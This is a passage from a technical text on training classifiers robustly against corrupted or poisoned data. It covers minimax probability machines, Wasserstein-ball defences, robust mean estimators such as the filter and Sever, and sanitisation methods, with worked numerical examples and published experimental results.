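An uncertainty set can consist of probability distributions instead of datasets. The minimax probability machine uses such a set and needs only each class's mean and covariance matrix. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues built it on a classical inequality. If a quantity has a known mean and standard deviation, the probability that it lies k or more standard deviations from the mean on a given side is at most 1/(1 + k²).

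For given weights, let m₁ and m₂ be the average scores of the two classes, with m₁ the larger, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of those scores. The best threshold is the same number of standard deviations, κ, from both averages:

m₂ + κs₂ = m₁ − κs₁, so κ = (m₁ − m₂)/(s₁ + s₂).

The method chooses the weights that maximize κ. This guarantees that the error is at most 1/(1 + κ²) on each class, and therefore on any mixture of the two.

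Suppose the two classes are separated using one feature, with means of 0 and 6 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then κ is 6/(1 + 2) = 2, the threshold is at 2, and the error is guaranteed to be at most 20%. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the first class takes the value 2 with probability 20% and −0.5 otherwise, it has the required mean and standard deviation, and 20% of it lies on the threshold. If both classes followed normal distributions, the error at the same threshold would be about 2.3%. Lanckriet and colleagues show that assuming normal distributions changes the error the method predicts but never the boundary it chooses.

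They compared the guarantee with actual accuracy on five standard datasets, training on 90% of each and testing on the rest. The figures are percentages for linear classifiers, averaged over 50 random splits.

| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy on test data | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 63.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
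| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 73.8 | 70.1 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 | 86.7 |

The guarantee held every time, but the guaranteed accuracy was often far below the accuracy achieved, and for diabetes it was worse than a coin toss. The guarantee is therefore more useful as a lower limit than as a prediction.

Because the designer estimates the means and covariances from data, the guarantee should allow for errors in them, as in the 2002 paper by Lanckriet and colleagues. In the one-feature example, if each mean could be off by 0.5, the worst case has means of 0.5 and 5.5. Then κ is 5/3, and the guaranteed maximum error rises from 20% to about 26%.

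Poisoning can cause much larger errors. If 1% of the values recorded for the first class are 1,000, its estimated mean becomes about 10 and its standard deviation almost 100. The first class then appears to lie above the second, and the classifier mislabels nearly all genuine members of the first class. The guaranteed error rises to 99.8%, so the designer can at least see that something is wrong. If the data may contain such values, the method needs estimates of the mean and covariance that a small fraction of extreme values cannot change much.

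### Balls of distributions

Distributionally robust training prepares for the worst case in a ball of distributions with radius r. It often uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Formally,

W(P, R) = inf over Π of ∫ ‖z − z′‖ dΠ(z, z′).

Here z is an example with its label, and Π is a transport plan that specifies how much probability to move from each z to each z′ to turn P into R. If each of 1,000 emails has a weight of 1/1,000, moving 50 of them by a distance of 2 gives an average distance of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, the same as moving all 1,000 by 0.1.

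Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, used this distance to build a defence against data poisoning. The argument needs a limit on how fast the loss can change. Suppose that moving an example by a distance t changes the model's loss on it by at most Lt. The smallest such L is the loss's Lipschitz constant. A plan that moves a share p of the probability by a distance t raises the average loss by at most pLt. Added up over the whole plan, the increase is at most L times the plan's cost, and so

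worst-case loss ≤ training loss + rL.

Minimising the right-hand side is again regularised training. For the hinge loss with fixed labels, L is ‖w‖, so the penalty added to the average loss is r‖w‖. This is the penalty of Xu and colleagues with r = c/n. For other losses L can be larger, and with squared error it also depends on how large the inputs and outputs can be.

The bound protects against poisoning only if the ball contains the clean distribution P. Farokhi assumes Huber contamination, with Q as the attacker's distribution. To turn the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ back into P, one can leave the genuine part in place and move only the poison, at a cost of at most ηW(Q, P). The observed sample also differs from the mixture by chance. Let ζ be a limit on that difference that holds with probability at least 1 − γ. With the same probability, the clean distribution lies within

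r = ζ + ηW(Q, P)

of the observed data, and the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most its training loss plus rL. (Farokhi uses β for both η and γ, but the corruption rate and the probability of failure need not be equal.) The proof requires no knowledge of the attacker's costs or motives, which Farokhi presents as an advantage over game-theoretic methods.

Setting the radius requires knowing how far the poison is from the clean data. Suppose η is 5%, the weights have length 5 and the sample is large enough that ζ is negligible. If the poison is at a distance of 1, the penalty for the hinge loss is 0.05 × 1 × 5 = 0.25. At a distance of 10 it is 2.5, and at 1,000 it is 250. An attacker who can insert values of any size can therefore make the required radius as large as they like. By contrast, moving the poison from 10 to 1,000 would barely change a median.

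Limiting the range of each feature can still leave a radius large enough to force all the weights to zero. If the designer rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and rejects anything outside that range, two emails with d features can be at most √d apart. At η = 5%, the poison could then contribute as much as 0.05√d to the radius, before counting wrong labels. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their averages differ by at most 0.1 in every feature. The distance D between the averages is then at most 0.1√d, so a radius of 0.05√d is at least D/2 and forces all the weights to zero. Differences that small are normal for words, because most words appear in only a few messages.

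One way around this is to measure distance after ignoring a fraction η of the data. The radius then only has to cover small errors in the rest, not poisoned examples far from the clean data. But the ignored fraction could include genuine examples, so the guarantee needs an assumption about the clean data, such as a limit on its spread.

The sampling term ζ can be a problem even without an attacker. In large samples, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/p), where p is the number of features plus outputs and p > 2. With ten features and one output, halving ζ takes 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as much data. The theorem's radius is therefore too large to use for a filter with thousands of word counts.

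Farokhi tested the method on 1,599 wine ratings, 506 house-price records and 48,842 census records. The attacks replaced the features of some records with random noise, gave some wines the top score of 10, or reversed the recorded income group in the census data. With enough poisoned data, the regularised models did better than the unregularised ones. The improvement was clear on the wine data, although the regularised models did worse there when no data was poisoned. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Farokhi compared several penalty strengths instead of calculating one from the theorem. The results are evidence that regularisation helps against crude poisoning, but they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

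### Choosing the size of the set

A known tolerance is the best basis for the size of the set, but adding up the largest possible errors makes the set too big. Suppose a designer has 1,000 temperature readings, each with an error between −0.5 and 0.5 degrees, all values equally likely. The sizes of the errors could add up to 500 degrees, but on average they add up to 250, and the chance that they exceed 258 is only about 5%. A limit of 258 is therefore about half the maximum, and the worst-case bound still holds with 95% probability. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing a limit this way, so that the total error is unlikely to exceed it. They also show that if the designer has only a rough idea of the total error, using its expected value as the limit minimises the worst-case loss averaged over the possible totals.

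When the tolerance is unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The differences between the halves give an idea of how large the set should be and in which directions it should extend. Many designers try several sizes and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The best size for average accuracy may be smaller than the expected number of errors. In one of Globerson and Roweis's digit tests, with 50 pixels missing at random, the best K was 25, because random deletions do less harm than the worst ones.

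Held-out data are a poor test of a model if they come from the same corrupted source as the training data. A model that has learned the errors an attacker introduced will score well on data that contain the same errors, and the designer may conclude that no protection is needed. Testing on a small set of examples from a trusted source avoids this.

If the set of possible errors is too large, the trained model becomes less accurate, first on rare kinds of example. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in only 30 of 1,000 emails, all of them fake-invoice scams, and the filter records it as 1 if present and 0 if not. The designer measures the error in each email by the largest change in any feature and limits the total across all emails to c. The matching penalty is c times the sum of the absolute weights. Raising the weight of "invoice" by one unit can reduce the total loss by at most 30, one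 for each scam, but adds c to the penalty. If c is above 30, training therefore leaves the weight at zero. A limit of 30 allows an average error of only 0.03 per email, so even a limit that looks cautious can prevent the filter from using the one word that identifies the scam.

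## Estimating reliably when some examples are arbitrary

Worst-case training works poorly when some values are wildly wrong, because an uncertainty set wide enough to include them can drive all the weights to zero. Robust statistics instead limits how many examples can be bad, rather than how wrong they can be. It allows a fraction η of the data to take any value and assumes the rest are genuine. Most of the theory is about estimating an average, which is also the main step in training a model.

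### Classical estimators and two bad values

Suppose ten genuine measurements are 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, with an average of 10. If a faulty instrument records the 7 as 100 and the 13 as 1,000, the average jumps to 118, but the median rises only to 10.5, halfway between the two middle values. Three other classical estimators do about as well as the median.

To compute the **trimmed mean**, the analyst drops the two largest and two smallest values. The other six are 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 14, and their average is 11.

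**Huber's M-estimator**, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is a compromise between the average and the median. It applies the squared loss to values within a distance c of the estimate, and a linear loss to values further away. Nearby values therefore pull on the estimate in proportion to their distance, while distant ones all pull with the same force, c. With c = 2, the pulls balance at 10.8. The five values below 10.8 pull down with forces of 2, 2, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The five above it pull up with forces of 0.2, 1.2, 2, 2 and 2, with 14 and 1,000 pulling equally hard. Each side adds up to 7.4.

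**Median-of-means** splits the data at random into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. For example, the blocks (6, 12), (9, 11), (8, 14), (10, 100) and (10, 1,000) have averages of 9, 10, 11, 55 and 505, and the median of these is 11. Two bad values, such as 100 and 1,000 here, can corrupt at most two of the five blocks, so the median is always the average of an uncorrupted block or lies between two such averages.

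An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad values that can push its answer arbitrarily far from the truth. The table gives this fraction as a number of values out of ten.

| Estimator | Answer with two bad values | Bad values needed to ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 118 | 1 |
| Median | 10.5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean (two from each end) | 11 | 3 |
| Huber's M-estimator (c = 2) | 10.8 | 5 |
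| Median-of-means (five blocks) | 11 | 3 |

The breakdown point does not show how large the error can be before an estimator fails completely. That depends on the genuine data. If all the analyst knows is that they have a finite standard deviation σ, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of

σ(√(ln(2/δ)/n) + √η),

where n is the number of values and δ the accepted probability of failure. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that median-of-means achieves this rate, as the trimmed mean was already known to do. The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the second does not. With η and δ both at 1%, the second term is the larger one beyond about 530 values. After that, extra data barely reduces the error, which stays around 0.1σ if one ignores constant factors.

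If extreme values are as rare as in a Gaussian distribution, the trimmed mean's error falls to the order of ση√ln(1/η), or about 0.02σ at η = 1%. De Juan and Mazuelas show that median-of-means only reaches ση^⅔, or about 0.05σ, because larger blocks reduce one source of error but increase another. In a lopsided distribution, the median of the block averages differs from the true mean by about σ/m, where m is the number of values per block. Each bad value also spoils a whole block, which adds an error of about ση√m. The two errors are equal when m is η^(−⅔), or about 22 values at η = 1%.

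This conflict does not arise for symmetric data. The University of Washington's notes show that the plain median of Gaussian data errs by at most about 2.5ησ when there are enough values and η is small.

### Why these tools fail with many features

A filter that counts 10,000 different words treats each email as a point in 10,000 dimensions. The obvious robust estimate of the average email is the median of each feature separately. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer measures error as the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true average.

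Vepakomma describes an attack on this estimate in which every bad point is far too high in every feature at once. Each median then moves by about η, which is almost nothing. But d errors of size η combine to a distance of

√(d × η²) = η√d.

With η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that is 1. The best efficient methods for Gaussian data have an error of roughly 0.02. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

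The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order η√d. Deleting points far from the centre doesn't prevent an error of this size either. With 10,000 features, many small deviations add up, so a typical genuine point is about √d = 100 from the mean. An adversary can put all the bad points at a distance of 100 in a single direction. None of them is unusually far away, but together they move the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

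John Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median in the 1970s. A Tukey median is a point for which every flat cut through it leaves about half the data on each side. On Gaussian data, its error is of order η regardless of the number of features, but computing it is NP-hard. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe an alternative that is equally accurate but takes time exponential in d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) points out that the shortcuts statisticians use for a related estimator of the data's spread also work poorly in high dimensions. For decades, no known estimator was both accurate and fast enough to use on data with many features.

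### The filter

Two groups solved this problem independently in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of features. Their simpler method is the filter:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most. (This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software finds quickly.)
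3. If the variance in that direction is no larger than genuine data would show, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average in that direction, remove the most extreme points and go back to step 1.

The filter relies on the same fact as the 2009 algorithm of Klivans and colleagues for linear classifiers, which is that bad points cannot move the average far without increasing the variance. Suppose a fraction η of the points moves the average by Δ in some direction. Those points must lie about Δ/η away in that direction, and variance depends on squared distance, so they add about

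η × (Δ/η)² = Δ²/η

to the variance. At η = 1%, moving the average by 1 adds 100 to a variance that should be 1. Moving it by 0.1 adds 1, which doubles the variance. Moving it by 0.02 adds only 0.04, which is hard to tell from the natural variation of the data, and this is roughly the error that remains.

The filter does not have to find every bad point. If the bad points are scattered in random directions, their effects on the average mostly cancel, so leaving them in does little harm. Diakonikolas and Kane make this precise with a condition they call stability, which requires that deleting any small fraction of the genuine sample barely changes its average or its variance in any direction. Let s be the furthest that such a deletion can move the average. If the largest variance among the remaining points is 1 + λ, their average is within the order of

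s + √(ηλ)

of the truth, whichever bad points are still there. Step 3 therefore checks the answer as well as ending the search.

Step 4 must remove more bad points than good ones. For Gaussian data, the designer can compare the number of extreme points with the number expected. Among a million emails, about 2,700 genuine ones should lie more than three standard deviations from the mean in any given direction. If 12,700 emails lie that far out, nearly four fifths of them are bad, and the filter can delete the whole group.

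If the designer knows only a limit on the variance, there is no expected number of extreme points to compare with, so the filter deletes points at random from the most extreme fraction η, with probability proportional to their squared distance from the average. On average, this removes at least as many bad points as genuine ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least two thirds, the filter never deletes more than a fraction 6η of the genuine points.

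The table gives the error and the amount of data needed under three assumptions. The figures are for η = 1% and d = 10,000, and the sample sizes omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the designer knows about genuine data | Order of the error | At η = 1% | Order of the sample size | With 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or thinner tails, variance 1 in every direction | η√ln(1/η) | 0.02 | d/η² | 100 million |
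| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | η^¾ | 0.03 | d/η^(3/2) | 10 million |
| Variance of at most σ² in every direction | σ√η | 0.1σ | d/η | 1 million |

(A bound on fourth moments limits how often extreme values occur, but less strictly than Gaussian tails do.) These rates hold even under nasty noise and are the best possible for their assumptions, up to constants. The exception is data known to be exactly Gaussian, where slow methods can reach an error of order η. At η = 1%, the difference is about a factor of two. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no fast algorithm can close this gap using only averages over the data, as the algorithms Kearns studied for random label noise do. If the adversary can add points but not remove any, a more elaborate filter reaches order η.

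*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses a different method. Its algorithm first removes or shrinks the most extreme points, which limits the total variance that the remaining bad points can add. Those points can then inflate the variance in only a small share of directions, so the ordinary average is reliable in the half of the directions with the least variance. The algorithm keeps the average for that half and repeats the process on the other half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. With 10,000 features, this takes about 14 rounds.

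The error of Lai and colleagues' method grows slowly with the number of features d, by a factor of √ln d, which is about 3 for 10,000 features. But their results cover a wider range of distributions than those for the 2016 version of the filter. They took inspiration from Brubaker's 2009 algorithm for data that mix several well-separated Gaussian groups.

The designer can use the filter without knowing η exactly. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running it with a series of guesses, each slightly larger than the last, and then using additional data to choose among the results. This data may also be corrupted, as long as the corrupted fraction is no higher than in the original data.

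### From averages to trained models

An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, giving the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that parameter changes. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters until the average gradient is close to zero, so that no small change would reduce the average loss much. Corrupted examples shift this average, so training stops where their gradients cancel those of the good examples, even though the average over the good examples alone is far from zero.

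Robust training is therefore a problem of estimating the mean gradient. One solution is to run a robust estimator at every training step, but this is slow. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed a faster method. It trains the model as usual, calculates each example's gradient at the final parameters and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples most extreme in that direction and retrains, repeating until the variance is no longer excessive.

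Sever's guarantee requires the gradients of genuine examples to have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, the average gradient on clean data at the final parameters is at most of order σ√η, however many parameters there are. For some losses, including the hinge loss, a gradient this small means the loss is close to its minimum. But the general bound for linear classifiers is weak, because it limits the excess loss only to the order of η^¼. That is about 0.3 at η = 1%, while a classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1.

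The 2018 experiments gave better results than that bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron, each with 5,116 features, and a linear model on 3,084 chemical compounds to predict their biological activity. They added poisoned examples and compared Sever with six baselines. One baseline removed nothing, and most of the others removed the examples with the largest loss, largest gradient or greatest distance from the average.

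| Task | No poison | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1% poison (error rate) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug activity, 10% poison (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

Several baselines did worse than no defence on the regression tasks. They removed mostly genuine examples, which gave the poisoned ones more influence.

With 3% poison in the spam data, Sever's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. This happened because some poisoned emails were at first classified correctly by a large enough margin that the hinge loss gave them a gradient of zero. Sever could not detect them until it had removed other poisoned emails and retrained. These tests used two rounds of removal. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less on the six attacks that had caused high error.

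These experiments are better evidence for the practical method than for the theorem. At η = 1% and with 5,116 features, the theory requires a sample on the order of 500,000 emails, over a hundred times as many as the researchers had. They also used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of examples in each round, and they set that share using the true corruption rate. They took the attack on the spam filter from earlier work instead of designing one specifically to defeat Sever, though they searched for the attack settings that harmed Sever most.

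### When most of the data are bad

If half the data or more are bad, no method can reliably identify the true average. The bad points can imitate a genuine dataset with a different average, and nothing in the data shows which set is real. In 2017 Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant showed that learning is still possible if the algorithm may return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. Computer scientists call this list-decodable learning.

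The list must be longer when less of the data is genuine. If only 10% of the points are genuine, the other 90% can form nine convincing imitations of them, so the algorithm has to return about ten candidates. In general, if a fraction 1 − η of the points is genuine, the list's length must be of order 1/(1 − η).

Choosing the right candidate from the list then takes very little trustworthy data. Bahng and Zhang note that a single genuine example can be enough, even though one example is far too noisy to estimate the average. A company might collect product ratings from ten sources and suspect that only one is honest. It could compute ten candidate averages and use a few ratings it has verified to choose among them.

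List-decodable learning is also useful when data contain several genuine groups. If a dataset mixes ten equally large groups, the other 90% of the data can be treated as corruption when estimating the average of any one group. A list of about ten averages will include a good estimate for each group.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant's method, like Sever, applies to many kinds of model. In the Sever paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues criticised the earlier method because it has to solve a large, slow optimisation problem and gives noticeably worse results than ordinary training when the data are clean.

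### Faster methods and weaker assumptions

Many robust estimators need to know in advance how quickly the tails of the genuine data thin out. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, November 2026) removed this requirement. Its algorithms start by giving every point the same weight. At each step, they find the direction with the most variance and reduce the weights of points that lie far out along it. A cap on each weight prevents them from discarding more than a set share of the data, slightly above η. The same procedure achieves the best possible rate for whatever tails the data have, such as η^¾ if the fourth moments are bounded.

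Each step requires only the direction of greatest variance, so the algorithms are simple to program. They work as long as the share they may discard is below one third. Oliveira and colleagues observed the same threshold in their numerical experiments, and earlier research had shown that this kind of search can get stuck at a very poor answer when the share is higher.

The algorithms achieve the best rates only if the designer knows the covariance matrix, or knows that the variance is the same in every direction, even without knowing its size. Otherwise the error returns to the order of σ√η, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction. Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that efficient algorithms generally need around d² examples to improve on this, which is 100 million for 10,000 features.

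According to *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026), a designer who knows a limit on the variance can also estimate the mean faster, in little more time than it takes to read the data. When no limit is known, the paper uses a slower method.

Very fast methods tend to have weaker guarantees. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) presents an estimator that runs in time proportional to the size of the dataset. Its guarantee is the best known for a method that fast, but some slower methods have stronger guarantees.

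Constants can also make a theorem about a fast method useless in practice. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) restates the guarantee of a method by Jules Depersin and Guillaume Lecué that splits the data into blocks, as median-of-means does. The proof requires at least 300 blocks for every bad point, so it covers corruption rates only up to about 0.33%. To guarantee success with 95% probability, it also requires about 540,000 blocks. The method may still work well outside these limits.

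Researchers have paid less attention to error margins than to estimates. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of margins that remain valid in high dimensions when η is unknown. It finds that not knowing η makes such margins less precise, and links this loss of precision to the difficulty of computing them. So a designer who doesn't know η can still get a good estimate by trying several values of η, but will find it harder to tell how good that estimate is.

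### Where the guarantees fail

**The designer may be wrong about the variance of the genuine data.** Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the designer allows up to 4. Bad points can then add 3 to the variance without triggering the filter. At η = 1%, that lets them move the average by √(0.01 × 3), or about 0.17, instead of 0.02. If the designer instead expects a variance of 1 when it is really 4, the filter keeps deleting genuine points because their natural variation looks like corruption.

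This mistake is easy to make with real data because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note in the Sever paper, datasets often vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. No single limit on variance suits every direction. The designer could estimate the whole covariance matrix robustly, but that takes far more data. The 2016 algorithm for Gaussian data needs on the order of d²/η² examples, or about a trillion for 10,000 features and η = 1%.

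**The filter may remove a rare but genuine group.** An example from Bahng and Zhang shows why no algorithm can rule this out. Suppose a feature is 10 for 1% of emails and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is just under 1. An adversary who controls 1% of the data could produce the same dataset from emails that are all genuinely 0. The true average is 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any estimate from this dataset must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. This is why the error cannot fall below the order of σ√η when the designer knows only a limit on the variance.

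The 30 fake invoices among the designer's 1,000 emails are at risk for this reason. They share unusual words, so they all lie in the same direction from the average, as coordinated poison would. Sever could also delete them if the model classifies them badly, because their gradients would then be large and similar, which is the pattern Sever is designed to detect. The guarantee on the average can still hold if they are deleted, because 3% of the emails have a limited effect on the average. A person who reads the deleted emails would probably notice that 30 of them describe the same kind of fraud.

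**There may be too few examples for the number of features.** In a small sample, some directions have a high variance by chance, even if every point is genuine. For n examples of Gaussian data with d features and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample is about (1 + √(d/n))². The designer has to set the filter's limit at least that high, which can let bad points go undetected. The table shows the effect for 10,000 features and η = 1%.

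| Number of examples | Error of the average without corruption | Largest variance in a clean sample | Shift that bad points can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.01 |

With 10,000 examples, chance alone makes the average wrong by about 1, so removing every bad point would barely improve it. The error is smaller if the features are strongly related to one another, because Oliveira and colleagues' bound depends on the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, not on the number of features. If that ratio is 100, the average of 10,000 examples is wrong by about 0.1 times the standard deviation in the most variable direction.

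## Removing or down-weighting suspicious examples

The proof behind the variance-based filter requires a known limit on the variance and more examples than many designers have. In practice, designers often use simpler rules to remove suspicious examples. Security researchers call this sanitisation. Related methods correct suspicious labels or give the examples less weight. These rules can work well against accidents and crude attacks, but most have no guarantee against an attacker who knows them.

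### Comparing an example with the rest of the data

One common filter measures how far each example is from its class centroid, the average of all examples with the same label. It deletes an email labelled "spam" if it is too far from the average spam email. The designer usually sets the cut-off by choosing what share of the data to discard. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the example of discarding the most distant 5% of each class. On clean data, the filter still deletes that share, all of it valid examples, and is most likely to delete rare kinds such as the fake invoices.

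Nearest-neighbour relabelling changes labels instead of deleting examples. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a method that finds the k most similar examples to each example. If the share of these neighbours with their most common label reaches a chosen threshold, the method gives the example that label. A higher threshold changes fewer labels, which limits the damage to clean data but also weakens the protection. A larger k works better when more labels are wrong.

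Paudice and colleagues tested the method on tumour records, handwritten digits and spam, with 100 training examples each. An attacker who flipped the most harmful 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 to 6. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the tumour and spam data, but left it slightly higher on the digits. On clean data, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed correct labels where the two classes overlap.

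These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose k using another 100 examples that the attacker could not touch. A designer with that many trusted examples could train on them instead. The attack was also not designed to get past the relabelling. Like confident learning, the method would probably miss 30 fake invoices all marked as legitimate, because they all have the same wrong label.

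Another approach uses the fact that many attacks are brief. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) applied it to software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the software learns to treat that attack as normal. The researchers split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. They then ran all 100 models on every packet (a small unit of network data) in a further 100 hours of traffic, removed any packet that more than a fraction V of the models classed as abnormal, and trained the detector on what was left.

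The designer has to choose the voting threshold V and the length of the slices. Very short slices produce poorly trained models, while long ones leave fewer models to vote. If an attack appears in a fraction p of the slices, only 1 − p of the models are likely to vote against it. The filter therefore removes the attack only if 1 − p is greater than V. The best values of V were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. With V at 0.35, an attack has to appear in at least 65% of the slices to survive.

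This filtering raised the detection rate of a detector called Anagram from zero to 100% on three web and mail servers. It also increased false alarms. On the worst-affected server, they rose from 0.01% to 0.34% of packets, or about 2,200 extra false alarms in a test with 656,000 packets, of which 70 were attacks. A second detector, Payl, improved less. On one server its detection rate rose from zero to 77%, but its false alarms rose from 0.8% to 6.6%.

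Cretu and colleagues then put the same attack in every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. To counter this, they proposed that organisations exchange models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them at once.

### Measuring the effect on training

A designer can also test directly whether an example harms the model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed such a test for the SpamBayes filter. It trains the filter on 20 emails, with and without the suspect email, and compares the two versions on 50 others. It does this five times with different emails and rejects the suspect if the average harm exceeds a threshold.

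The researchers tested this on the attack that fills emails with common words to make the filter block legitimate mail. On average, adding one attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails out of about 25 in each test, while adding one ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more errors. Any threshold between those figures catches every attack email and rejects none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. With a sample that small, however, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be about 2.5%. The rule is also slow, since a million emails would require five million small training runs.

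The rule failed against attacks on a single future message. For example, a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. In the experiments, 300 such emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages, even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words. These emails have little effect on the 50 test emails, so the rule accepts them.

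Trimmed-loss training applies the idea of the trimmed mean to whole models. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) train a model on all the data, keep the fraction of examples with the lowest loss, retrain on those and repeat. They had noticed that neural networks learn clean examples sooner than corrupted ones, so a high loss early in training suggests corruption. The designer must choose the fraction to keep.

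The table shows how much this choice affects accuracy, in per cent, on a small set of handwritten digits in which all mislabelled images of a given digit had the same wrong label. The middle columns show the results of keeping 5, 10 or 15 percentage points less than the true share of clean data.

| Clean share | No filter | Centroid filter | Trimmed, 5 points less | 10 points less | 15 points less | Clean data only |
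|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 70% | 80.7 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| 90% | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 |

When 40% of the labels were wrong, even a poor choice was far better than no filter. When 10% were wrong, filtering could help very little, and discarding too much did more harm than the wrong labels. The centroid filter helped only slightly at any level of label noise.

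Shen and Sanghavi also tested trimming against backdoors, using 250 marked images in a training set of about 50,000. After ordinary training, the trigger worked on at least 96% of marked test images. Trimming 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images, reduced this to at most 1.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point. The method worked poorly unless the early rounds of training stopped before the network had learned the marked images. Poison that is easy to learn would remove the difference in loss that trimming depends on.

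Reweighting avoids a sharp cut-off. The method of Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, needs only a cap c on the corruption rate. It gives example i a weight πᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1, and chooses the model and the weights together to minimise

Σᵢ πᵢℓᵢ, subject to −Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ ≥ ln((1 − c)n),

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i. The left side of the constraint is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. It equals ln m when m examples share the weight equally, so the constraint keeps the equivalent of at least (1 − c)n examples. The best weights are proportional to e^(−ℓᵢ/λ), where λ depends on c, so an example's weight falls smoothly as its loss rises.

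A slightly low cap is less dangerous with reweighting than with trimming. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are bad, all the bad emails have the same loss, and all the genuine ones share a lower loss. With a cap of 5%, both methods eliminate the bad emails. With a cap of 3%, trimming removes only 30 of them, and the other 20 make up 2.1% of the remaining data. Reweighting leaves the 50 bad emails with about 0.7% of the total weight.

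A high cap loses useful information when the data are clean. With a cap of 40%, 1,000 genuine emails may count for no more than 600, and the emails that the model fits worst lose the weight. Osama and colleagues tested the method on tumour records after relabelling 40 malignant cases as benign, which corrupted about 10% of the training data. With a cap of 15%, accuracy rose from 89.4% under ordinary training to 91.2%. Missed cancers fell from 28 to 21, while false alarms rose from one to three. Only five more patients out of 274 were classified correctly, in a single test, so chance could explain the improvement.

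### A limit on what can get past a filter

Experiments with particular attacks cannot rule out a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given amount of poison. Their filter combines two rules. Let μ_y be the centroid of the class with label y, and μ₋y that of the other class. An example (x, y) passes if

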